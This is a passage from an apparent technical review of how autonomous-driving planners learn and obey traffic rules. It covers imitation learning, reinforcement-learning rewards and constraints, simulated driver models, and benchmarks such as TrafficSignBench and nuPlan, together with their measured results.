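Ma and colleagues argue for strict compliance because they think planners that consider only collisions will confuse human drivers, lose their trust and perhaps cause accidents. A driver who wants to turn across the ego vehicle's path relies on it to stop at red lights, signal before it turns and go when it has priority. If the ego vehicle gives way when it has priority, as the planner without traffic rules did in Shu and colleagues' test, both cars may wait for each other, or both may go at the same time.

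But predictability can also be a reason to follow custom rather than the law. If most drivers continue through a light that has just turned yellow, the driver behind may not expect the ego vehicle to stop. A defender of strict compliance can reply that the driver behind has a duty to keep a safe distance, and that customs differ between cities and are harder to look up than laws. That duty determines who is to blame for a collision but doesn't prevent it. Predictability therefore supports strict compliance most strongly for rules that nearly everyone obeys, such as stopping at a red light. The argument is much weaker for speed limits, although a car can often keep to the limit in the slow lane without surprising anyone.

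Ma and colleagues tested strict compliance with four Chinese motorway rules, on speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking. Their program checks the planner's predicted trajectory for seven kinds of violation. If it finds one, it replaces the target speed or lane with a lawful one, for example by cancelling a lane change when the next lane is unsafe. If corrections conflict, following distance takes priority. On recorded driving, the program raised the compliance rate from 13.85% to 84.46% and eliminated "active" violations, which suggests that other vehicles caused the rest, for instance by cutting in.

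The initial 13.85% isn't a fair measure of Chinese drivers. The recordings came from congested roads, so the researchers doubled all the speeds and gaps, and they tested only the left lane. They encoded the law as requiring a gap of at least 50 metres, or at least 100 metres above 100 km/h. The surrounding cars followed recordings, so they could not move into the large gaps the ego vehicle left. The test therefore shows that a program can enforce these rules, but not how human drivers would respond.

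### Do other drivers hit self-driving cars from behind?

If lawful driving surprises people, we would expect human drivers to rear-end self-driving cars unusually often. At first sight, crash reports support this. In most of the crashes that companies reported to California between 2014 and 2017, a human driver rear-ended a self-driving car, which was usually stopped or nearly stopped.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares US reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind.

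This ratio would be low even if other drivers hit driverless cars no more often than they hit each other, as long as driverless cars hit fewer vehicles themselves. There is good evidence that they do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists only one collision in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle in 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators. That collision happened in simulation, when another car cut in and immediately braked.

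Jang also considers whether driverless cars cause rear-end collisions by braking abruptly. About 52% of the driverless cars that were rear-ended were stationary when hit, compared with 65% of the human-driven cars, and Jang concludes that the data show no sign of this problem. But a car that brakes too sharply is often still moving when the car behind hits it, so this comparison can't rule the problem out.

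Crash rates would be better evidence, but only a few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate them. Jang cites a 2026 analysis in which Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. A reduction that large limits how many extra rear-end collisions there could be, though it doesn't give their rate separately. Insurance claims are less useful here. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. But these were liability claims, and a driver who hits a car from behind is usually liable, so the study would miss most collisions that a Waymo car provoked by surprising another driver.

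Results also differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was below the benchmark for human drivers and Cruise's was well above it. Both companies drove in the same city under the same law, so the crash rates of self-driving cars as a group provide little evidence about the effects of obeying it. None of these studies makes the comparison needed to resolve the dispute, which is between a strictly lawful car and an otherwise identical one that follows local custom.

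### Learning to drive among people

Some recent learning methods use predictions of what human drivers will do. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, trained a policy for a three-lane German motorway. One neural network chooses a lane every two seconds, and another sets the acceleration ten times a second. Both receive the positions and speeds of six nearby vehicles, along with predictions of where the vehicles ahead will be one and two seconds later. A separate network, trained on recordings of real drivers, makes these predictions. The policy also receives two estimates of whether to change lanes, one learned from human driving and one from a hand-written formula that checks for safe gaps.

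Fang and colleagues tested the policy in a simulator against two earlier reinforcement-learning methods, one by Ni and colleagues and one by Peng and colleagues. The tests covered ordinary traffic, traffic about 50% denser, and a scene in which a vehicle ahead suddenly stops for three seconds.

| Collision rate | Ordinary traffic | Dense traffic | Sudden stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
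| Ni and colleagues | 1.4% | 1.8% | 24.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2.7% | 1.8% | 24.1% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the predictions. In ordinary traffic, the two networks alone had a collision rate of 3.4%. Adding the lane-change estimates lowered it to 2.6%, and adding the predictions lowered it to 0.1%.

However, a car driven entirely by hand-written formulas had no collisions in ordinary traffic. It averaged 147 km/h and the learned policy 159 km/h, so learning made the car faster but no safer. The researchers don't report how the formula-driven car handled the sudden stop, where the comparison would have been most useful.

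The reward encodes safety, speed and comfort, but very little traffic law. The policy loses 100 points for a collision and 1 for a lane change, and is also penalized for accelerating or braking harder than 4 m/s². Its reward rises with speed up to 180 km/h, and it loses a point if it leaves the range from 72 to 180 km/h, which is the only legal limit in the reward. The reward doesn't require the car to keep right or discourage it from passing on the right, which German law generally forbids on motorways.

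*Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) covers slightly more traffic law. Its policy crosses a junction with traffic lights among cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and is trained with separate constraints for the lights and for each kind of road user. The number of road users at a junction keeps changing, but a neural network normally needs an input of fixed length. Earlier methods listed a fixed number of the nearest road users in order of distance, so the input jumped whenever two pedestrians swapped places in the list. Ren and colleagues instead pass each road user through the same small network and add up the results, which gives an input of fixed length that doesn't depend on their order. They report better comfort, safety and compliance than with rule-based methods. Apart from those for the traffic lights,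 the constraints are about keeping a safe distance from other road users, not about who has priority.

### How realistic are simulated drivers?

The other cars in Fang and colleagues' simulator are not human. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration to

a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver prefers, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car settles at v₀. A second formula decides when to change lanes. Fang and colleagues fitted both to recordings of real traffic, but they list only one value for each setting, including a preferred speed of 130 km/h. The simulated drivers therefore vary much less than the human drivers whom the policy is supposed to anticipate.

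The IDM formula doesn't include cars in the next lane, so when the ego vehicle signals and starts to move across, an IDM driver doesn't react until it is directly ahead, and then may brake hard. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, measured how much this matters on nuPlan, a widely used closed-loop benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They replaced the IDM drivers with SMART, a neural network trained to reproduce how recorded vehicles moved, and reran the same planners. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and safety margins. If the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, the score is zero.

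| Planner | Standard scenes | Hard scenes | Lane changes in dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (hand-written) | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 | 62 → 46 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 | 66 → 29 |

In each cell, the first score is with IDM drivers and the second is with SMART drivers. Nearly every planner scored lower with SMART drivers in the standard scenes. IDM drivers leave large gaps and yield early, which had inflated the planners' scores. In some scenes with several lanes, though, scores rose because SMART drivers make room for a car that is trying to change lanes.

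The change also affected which planner scored best. CaRL and PDM-Closed tied in the standard scenes with IDM drivers, and CaRL moved ahead with SMART drivers. In dense traffic, CaRL led with IDM drivers, but its score fell from 66 to 29 with SMART drivers, well behind PDM-Closed. CaRL had trained with IDM drivers, and Hagedorn and colleagues suspect that it came to depend on their behaviour. The dense test has only ten scenes, so the exact scores are unreliable, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. PDM-Closed often failed more safely, by not changing lanes.

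Imitation planners do worse once the other cars react at all. In *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the reinforcement-learning planner, Diffusion Planner's score drops from 90 to 83 when IDM drivers replace cars that repeat their recorded paths.

Using learned drivers doesn't settle a planner's score either, because different learned drivers produce different scores. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM drivers with a different neural network, and Diffusion Planner's score on the hard scenes rises from 69 to 76 instead of falling to 63. The difference is even larger for a replay of the human driver's own path, which scores 69 with IDM drivers, 64 with SMART and 86 with nuPlan-R's network. That network's drivers steer slightly to avoid conflicts, which may make them more forgiving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), changing one setting for how cautious or aggressive the simulated drivers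 are moves one planner's score from 12.4 to 19.6. A planner's rank therefore depends partly on how well it suits the simulated drivers used in the test.

SMART is probably closer to real traffic than IDM. Over eight seconds, its vehicles strayed an average of 0.75 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. But Hagedorn and colleagues made it choose the most probable movement every half second so that tests would be repeatable. This removes most of the unusual behaviour that makes human traffic difficult, such as a driver ignoring a yield sign.

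Simulated pedestrians and cyclists are even less realistic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that in nuPlan they repeat their recorded movements rather than react to the ego vehicle, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A pedestrian who was recorded stepping onto a crossing because a human driver stopped will step out at the same moment in simulation even if the planner drives on, and one who waited for a car to pass will keep waiting even after the planner has stopped.

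## Can a planner learn the rules by imitating good driving?

Most people in a large set of recordings stop at red lights and stay out of no-entry roads, so a planner that copied them perfectly would do the same. Imitation learning therefore seems to offer a way to teach traffic rules without writing them down. But training only rewards resemblance. It adjusts the planner's parameters θ to make this average as small as possible:

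L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − τᵢ‖²

Here sᵢ is one of N recorded situations, τᵢ is the trajectory the driver took, and π_θ(sᵢ) is the planner's output. The formula contains no rules. When a driver waits behind a delivery van, the recording shows a car standing still, and training has to link the wait to the oncoming cars and the solid line rather than to something else in the scene.

### What the recordings leave out

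Most driving is uneventful, so the moments when a rule changes what a driver does have little effect on a planner's average error. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found hard braking in about 1.5% of the frames of their driving data and pulling away from rest in about 2.8%. If a planner's trajectory were off by a metre in every hard-braking frame, that would add only about 1.5 centimetres to its average error, and an improvement of about 1.5 centimetres in all the other frames would make up for it.

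Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found at least one sign or traffic light in 59.1% of the training scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. However, few public datasets label them, and a sign often makes no difference to the recorded driving. For example, a car in a queue at 20 mph moves the same way whether the limit is 30 or 40.

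Zhang and colleagues trained several planners to predict the type and position of nearby signs and lights as an extra task. One planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.72 to 0.63 metres, and another's from 0.34 to 0.29 metres. The planners had probably been making too little use of the signs. These figures don't measure compliance, though, because a trajectory can be closer to a human's and still be illegal.

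The drivers being imitated also break rules. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports speeding in more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes. A planner trained only on those scenes gets no signal that speeding is a mistake.

### Copying the wrong cue

A planner can learn the wrong rule even from flawless driving. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an early example in which the planner's input included an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on almost exactly when the driver is braking, so a planner can learn to brake when the light is on. When that planner drives on its own, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. Researchers call this causal confusion or shortcut learning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that imitation learning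 is inherently vulnerable to it and that standard driving metrics can't distinguish it from real understanding.

A planner can take a shortcut with speed limits by matching the speed of the cars around it instead of using the sign. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to copy a hand-written driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The program knows the speed limit, but the planner receives only sensor data, in which signs are visible occasionally. The researchers therefore capped the program's speed at the limit or the usual speed of nearby traffic, whichever was lower. This makes the demonstrations easier to copy, and the planner scores 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes. However, the cap may also teach the planner to speed when the surrounding traffic does.

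Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found that their planner of the same name had learned a shortcut that would be dangerous behind the delivery van. The planner was trained to imitate a program that pulls out round an obstacle only when the opposite lane is clear, so in the training data, a car that has already turned towards that lane always has a clear road. In four scenes with oncoming traffic, the researchers rotated the planner's car by hand. Once it was turned about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's intended speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the other cars were still coming.

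PlanT 2.0 also learned to go round roadworks by responding to the cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the warning sign, it planned to drive straight on. *Fail2Drive* (2026) reports that four other models similarly tended to keep following the lane in unfamiliar situations, even when something blocked the whole road.

### A test in which breaking the rule pays

A fair test of rule learning needs scenes in which a planner that ignores the rule will break it. *TrafficSignBench* was designed to provide such scenes by adding 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, each with an automatic checker, to the MetaDrive simulator. Most of the signs have equivalents elsewhere, including 97% in Britain and 91% in Germany.

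The 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario, because three of them only end a restriction that another sign began, and three signs for minor roads have the same legal effect. The scenarios fall into four groups:

- priority (6 types), such as giving way at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks
- speed (4 types), including minimum as well as maximum speeds
- obstacles (8 types), such as detours, blocked roads and bus lanes
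- routing (11 types), such as no-entry signs, banned turns and one-way streets

The road layouts come from maps of Moscow. Each of the 29 scenario types has 80 maps for training and 20 others for testing, and each map has ten variants with different traffic, starting speeds and routes. This gives 29 × 20 × 10 = 5,800 test scenes.

The scenes make the rule easy to break. At a junction where the ego vehicle must give way, a line of cars sets off just as the ego vehicle approaches. In the routing scenes, two roads lead to the destination and a sign forbids the shorter one, so a planner that always takes the shorter one breaks the rule.

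A planner succeeds in a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination. Both conditions are needed because a parked car breaks hardly any of these rules, and a car that drives past a no-entry sign may arrive early. The joint score for a scene is c × d, where c is 1 if the checker records no violation, d is 1 if the car arrives, and each is 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average across the 29 scenario types.

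Eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. They were five versions of the hand-written IDM, two reinforcement-learning planners and PlanT 2.0. These scores are a poor guide to what imitation can teach, because only PlanT 2.0 learned by imitation. In its original form, its input has categories for stop signs and traffic lights but no other signs, so it can't learn to obey a no-entry sign, for example.

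### Giving the planner signs and lawful examples

PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of camera images. The network converts each object's position, size, direction and speed into a token, a fixed-length row of numbers. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then combines the tokens to produce a trajectory.

The researchers added a token for each nearby sign. They used a separate conversion for each class of sign, so the transformer receives different numbers for a no-entry sign and a speed-limit sign even if they stand in the same place.

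Many restrictions continue after the car has passed the sign, so the researchers also added a "sign-state" token, which holds the class and number of the sign currently in force. When a car passes a 40 km/h sign, the sign's own token disappears once the sign is out of range, but the sign-state token holds "maximum speed, 40" until the restriction ends, so the network doesn't have to keep a memory of the sign. These changes and a new output for speed increased the number of parameters by only 0.4%.

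The planner also needed demonstrations of lawful driving. The researchers gave each of the eight standard planners hand-written constraints for the signs, such as braking hard before a stop line, and ran all eight on the 23,200 training scenes. If one failed, they varied the scene until it succeeded. They kept only runs that obeyed the sign and reached the destination, and chose up to two per scene based on speed and comfort. They used about four-fifths of the resulting 36,828 trajectories for training and the rest for validation.

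The training compensates for weaknesses in ordinary recordings in several ways. Moments when the sign matters get extra weight, and no family of signs makes up more than a quarter of any training batch. When a sign restricts the direction of travel, the route given to the planner leads down the forbidden road, so the planner has to use the sign to get the right answer. Some examples start a metre to one side and five degrees off course, to teach the planner to return to the lawful path.

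After this training, PlanT 2.0's joint score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%:

| Planner (joint score, %) | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT 2.0, original | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| PlanT 2.0, after lawful demonstrations | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
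| PlanT 2.0, original with hand-written constraints | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| CaRL with hand-written constraints | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

The last two rows show planners that received the applicable rule directly. CaRL with constraints did best overall, but the retrained PlanT 2.0 beat every constrained planner on obstacles. It also did better overall than the original PlanT 2.0 with constraints, colliding in 12.0% of scenes compared with 28.5%. Constraints can stop a planner from breaking a rule, but they don't make it better at driving the lawful route.

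The hand-written constraints have the clearest advantage on priority rules. The retrained planner scored 57.2% on these, about 25 points below the original planner with constraints. To give way, a planner has to identify the sign and judge what other road users will do, so the same sign calls for different trajectories in different scenes.

The result is good evidence that one set of parameters can learn many rules from examples, but it doesn't show that imitation avoids the need to formalise them. The lawful demonstrators depended on hand-written constraints, and someone had to write a checker for every sign to select the successful runs. The trained planner can drive without this code, but teaching it another sign the same way would require more code.

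### Is the planner using the signs?

Retraining could have raised the score for other reasons, such as making PlanT 2.0 more cautious or more familiar with MetaDrive. To test this, the researchers ran the retrained planner twice on each of 580 scenes, one variant of each test map, and hid the identity of the signs in the second run. The signs stayed in the scene as unlabelled objects, and the sign-state token no longer identified the active sign.

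| Group | Joint score, signs shown → hidden (%) | Signs obeyed, shown → hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 55.5 → 12.6 | 71.4 → 18.5 |
| Speed | 96.3 → 17.5 | 98.8 → 18.8 |
| Obstacles | 83.8 → 5.6 | 89.4 → 11.9 |
| Routing | 65.6 → 23.4 | 98.2 → 50.9 |
| All | 72.8 → 15.4 | 90.3 → 28.9 |

The planner was clearly using the signs, since it broke the speed rules in about 81% of scenes without them and 1% with them. Some of the drop may have other causes, because removing an input that a network has always had during training can also disrupt its driving in general. But general disruption would not easily explain the difference in speed violations. The remaining 15.4% is higher than the original planner's 5.9%, which suggests training in the simulator helped a little by itself.

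Crosswalks were the one exception. The planner obeyed the rule in every crosswalk scene, whether or not it had the sign's identity, because the road markings and pedestrians also indicate a crossing. Relying on those cues is harmless here, and human drivers probably use them too.

The 90.3% compliance rate in the table applies only to these 580 scenes. Over all 5,800 test scenes, the retrained planner obeyed the sign 96.6% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because at a violation rate of 3.4%, 580 scenes should contain about 20 violations, and the smaller test had about 56. Crosswalk compliance differed in the opposite direction, at about 81% in the full test and 100% in the smaller one. The researchers explain neither difference, so both compliance rates call for some caution. The joint scores of the two tests are much closer, at about 72% and 73%.

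### Obeying the sign and still failing

Most of the retrained planner's failures came in scenes where it obeyed the sign's rule. It broke the rule in 198 of the 5,800 test scenes (3.4%), while in 1,430 (24.7%) it obeyed the rule but never reached the destination. With one of the routing signs, it always complied but succeeded in only 36% of scenes, because it often collided or left the road.

The design of the test partly explains this. The lawful route is longer than the forbidden one, so there are more chances to crash. A planner can also pass the compliance check by avoiding a banned turn but then fail to find another route. The planners with hand-written constraints had the same difficulty. Their compliance was between 94.3% and 98.4%, but their joint scores were only 64.3% to 80.0%.

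Compliance alone can also make a planner look better than it is, because a car that crashes before it reaches the sign has not broken the rule. But counting none of the 1,430 unfinished scenes would lower the retrained planner's compliance only from 96.6% to 95.5%, so crashes don't account for most of its good record. Its violations were concentrated at crosswalks and roundabouts, which had compliance of about 81% each and together produced 36.4% of all violations.

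### Why a good driving score can hide violations

CaRL and the retrained PlanT 2.0 reached their destinations almost equally often, in 73.7% and 74.8% of scenes, but CaRL usually broke the rule on the way. Its joint score was therefore 2.9%, compared with 72.3% for the retrained PlanT 2.0. Arrival rates alone would not show this difference.

The usual "driving score" combines progress with penalties for certain faults. Among the eight standard planners, CaRL had the highest driving score and the lowest joint score. Across these planners and the retrained one, the rank correlation between driving score and joint score was −0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. Collision rate correlated most strongly with joint score, at −0.93, but had almost no relation to success in the routing scenes. These correlations are rough because there were only nine planners, five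 of them versions of IDM.

A violation lowers a driving score only if the benchmark can detect it. PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive and later 5.9% on TrafficSignBench. The tests differ in other ways, including the simulator, but the gap shows that the Bench2Drive score reveals little about how a planner handles most signs. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that an earlier CARLA leaderboard let planners ignore stop signs completely, and that the original PlanT performed as well on it as the program it had copied, despite ignoring both stop signs and pedestrians.

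Even a separate compliance score can mislead if the scenes seldom test the rule. *DriveZero* (2026) includes results for LTF, a planner trained on human driving, on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. LTF's overall score was 25.1 out of 100, and it left the drivable area in 20% to 30% of scenes. Yet it scored 99.6% and 98.1% for traffic lights in the benchmark's two stages, probably because few of the short scenes include a red light that it could have run.

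A planner can also drive well but do poorly at keeping to the speed a passenger requests. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner SparseDriveV2 had a driving score of 94.6 but scored only 51.1 for keeping to the requested speed, the lowest of any planner in the comparison. It drove cautiously, which kept its driving score high whatever speed the passenger had requested.

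### Signs that the benchmark leaves out

TrafficSignBench covers simpler signs and excludes those that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, such as a sign for a bus lane that cars may use in the evening. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) studies these signs using MapDR, a dataset that records each sign's dates, times and permitted vehicles and the lanes it governs. The task is to extract each sign's rule and match it to the right lanes, but a model that can do this may still not obey the rule when driving.

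Each TrafficSignBench scene also centres on one rule. The benchmark doesn't systematically test what happens when two signs apply together or conflict, and it leaves out right-of-way rules that aren't signposted, such as priority to the right. The delivery van would be outside its scope too, because the restriction comes from a line on the road and the exception depends on why the van has stopped.

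Finally, the simulator gives the planner the type of each sign. On a real road, a planner that had learned a rule perfectly could still break it if the sign were dirty or hidden behind a lorry.

### Planners that have to see the signal

Planners that work from camera images have to learn to recognise signs and signals as well as obey them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four such models in CARLA and found that their compliance varied greatly between rules, even similar ones. TransFuser never exceeded 0.21 red-light violations per kilometre on any of four sets of routes, but it ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre on one set. LMDrive ran no stop signs on that set, but committed as many as 2.89 red-light violations per kilometre on another.

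Sudhakar and colleagues tried to improve obedience to traffic lights in a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and outputs driving actions. They gave more weight to recordings of braking and pulling away. They also added three tokens from which the network had to predict the colour of the light and the position of the stop line. After these changes, the planned trajectory crossed the line on red while the human driver stayed behind it in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%. Unnecessary stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

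That is a small gain for a model that could identify the light's colour about 94% of the time. The extra tokens make the network represent the light without ensuring that the trajectory depends on it. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), researchers altered a model's input. The model still correctly wrote in its reasoning that the car should wait at a red light, but its planned trajectory no longer had the car wait. They attribute this to shortcuts that the planner had learned from the text in its input.

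Aggregate figures for such models can again look more reassuring than they are. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) reports that after imitation training alone, the model passed 92.9% of checks on speed, following distance and priority. These checks project one action a short way ahead on held-out simulator data. The scenes were not designed to make the unlawful action attractive, so the figure is not comparable with a TrafficSignBench score.

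Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, come closer to a camera version of TrafficSignBench. They rebuilt real junctions as three-dimensional scenes, added stop signs where necessary, and rendered what a car's cameras would see while a hand-written program drove it through lawfully. In some scenes the sign applied only to the other road, so the car should carry on. After each of four rounds of training, they generated more examples of situations where the model still failed.

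After training, AutoVLA planned a proper stop before the line in 89.7% of test approaches, up from 10.0%, and ReCogDrive did so in 66.7%, up from 0%. Both models braked unnecessarily for the other road's sign in less than 4% of cases. But ReCogDrive gave way to cross traffic in only about 59% of cases, the same as before training. The test had only ten independent approaches, from two junctions, so the percentages are imprecise.

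Training must include scenes that call for no reaction. Luo and colleagues also trained the models to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and paired each scene with an identical one without a pedestrian. When they left out the paired scenes, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but it had learned to brake almost everywhere, and its progress on empty roads fell from 66.9% to 22.4% of the demonstrator's.

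Both models learned to obey stop signs less well when they had been trained on pedestrians first. AutoVLA planned a proper stop in 59.9% of approaches, compared with 89.7% when trained on stop signs alone, and ReCogDrive did so in 35.8%, compared with 66.7%. Both kept most of what they had learned about pedestrians. The training mix may explain part of the difference, because half of the newly generated examples in the later stage still concerned pedestrians.

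The stop-sign results are also open-loop, and the pedestrian tests show that open-loop results can be misleading. After open-loop training, AutoVLA planned far fewer collisions, but its collision rate when driving in simulation rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Its small errors took it into situations the demonstrations had not covered. Luo and colleagues then let it drive, recorded where it went, and had the demonstrator supply the correct trajectory from each of those positions. Two rounds of this reduced the collision rate to 12.3%.

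## Can reinforcement learning teach a planner the rules?

Reinforcement learning scores what the planner itself does, not how closely it resembles a human driver. Training adjusts the policy π to make its expected total reward as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns about a rule only through its score, so a program has to recognise the lawful manoeuvre, although nobody has to demonstrate it.

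### Penalties, limits and margins

The simplest way to include a rule is to subtract a penalty of w points from the reward at every step in which the car breaks the rule. An engineer can't predict from w alone how often the trained car will cross a solid line, because that also depends on how much reward the car gains by crossing.

A constraint lets the engineer choose the violation rate instead. Let J_R be the expected reward for everything else, J_k the expected violations of rule k, and d_k the limit on them. The policy should maximise J_R while keeping every J_k at or below d_k. Most methods turn this into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

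L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k·(J_k(π) − d_k)

Each multiplier λ_k is a penalty weight that training sets automatically. The policy changes to increase L, and then each multiplier changes according to how far the policy is from the limit:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η·(J_k − d_k))

Suppose the limit allows violations on 1% of drives, the policy breaks the rule on 6%, and the step size η is 10. The multiplier rises by 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5. If violations later fall to 0.5% of drives, the multiplier drops by 0.05, and training gives progress more weight relative to the rule.

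The reward can also be the rule's robustness, the margin by which the car satisfies or breaks the rule. This reward falls as the car gets closer to breaking the rule, whereas a penalty comes only afterwards. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin on the whole drive. Suppose the margins at three moments are 5, 5 and −1 on one drive, and 2, 2 and 2 on another. The totals are 9 and 6 (ignoring γ), so training favours the drive that breaks the rule. Counting only negative margins prevents this, but then the reward no longer falls before the car breaks the rule.

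### What do penalties cost?

Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, measured the effect of penalties on traffic as a whole. Forty simulated cars, all using the same policy, drove around a small network of one-way roads without traffic lights for 500 steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, a car's reward was

r = v/50 − b₁ − b₂ − b₃

where v is its speed and 50 is the maximum. Each b is 1 if the car breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The rules were to go no faster than 10 at or near a junction, to keep enough distance to stop, and to use the right-hand lane when it was free. The researchers repeated the training 20 times, both with these penalties and without them.

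Cars trained with the rules drove more slowly and collided less. As the researchers increased the traffic from 10 to 80 cars, collisions kept rising without the rules but stayed much lower with them. Beyond a certain number of cars, however, the roads with rule-trained cars became congested, and adding more cars no longer increased the total distance travelled.

A car at top speed earns 1 point per step and loses 1 for each broken rule, so breaking a rule just to go faster seldom raises its score, though breaking one to avoid a crash can. Talamini and colleagues see this as an advantage and describe the rules as "guidelines".

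The size of the trade-off between speed and safety is less certain, because the reward has no direct penalty for a collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends checking how much risk a reward would justify in exchange for other benefits. In one version of the experiment, a crashed car stood still for 20 steps and then carried on, so it lost only about four seconds of driving plus the time to regain speed. An ordinary collision penalty might have prevented many of those crashes without any traffic rules. In the other version, crashed cars disappeared for good and lost all later reward, and the rules still made traffic safer.

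The distance rule may also have slowed the cars more than it should. A car braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, but the paper's formula is 2a·v². The program represents an empty lane as a car at the limit of view. With a = 2 and a view of 50 metres, a car with an empty lane ahead would therefore break the rule as printed at any speed above about 3.3, and would break the corrected rule above about 13.

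Such faults are common. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded following rules of thumb for good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, rather than outcomes. Their advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". This is harder to apply to traffic law, because many rules prescribe behaviour and a violation matters even if nobody gets hurt. But it does help with exceptions. One of their examples of a rule of thumb is a penalty for overlapping the opposite lane, which would discourage the ego vehicle from passing the delivery van even when the law allows it.

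Penalising violations can teach a car to stop too often. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also penalises unnecessary stops, by as much as it rewards correct ones. Rewards based on distance to the stopping point still didn't produce consistent compliance, so the researchers added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle for the car to stop behind.

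### Learning when an exception applies

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on scenes much like the one with the van. They built 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each an 80-metre route with an object blocking the lane, and used 800 for training. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when the lane is blocked.

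The reward has three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. The car loses one point for breaking a rule, and for the lane and road rules the program multiplies this penalty by the distance travelled. When the car approaches an obstacle, the program also multiplies the lane and road penalties by 0.1 and leaves the collision penalty unchanged. If the paper's extra scaling factor for the lane rule is 1, the car normally loses 20 points for driving 20 metres outside the lane, but only 2 near an obstacle. The car earns 60 points for finishing in its original lane and 10 for finishing outside it.

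The reward program receives a signal from the simulator when an obstacle is near, but the policy receives only an overhead image of the road, so it has to learn to recognise the exception from that image. The policy was trained on ordinary driving for the first 3,000 steps and on blocked lanes after that.

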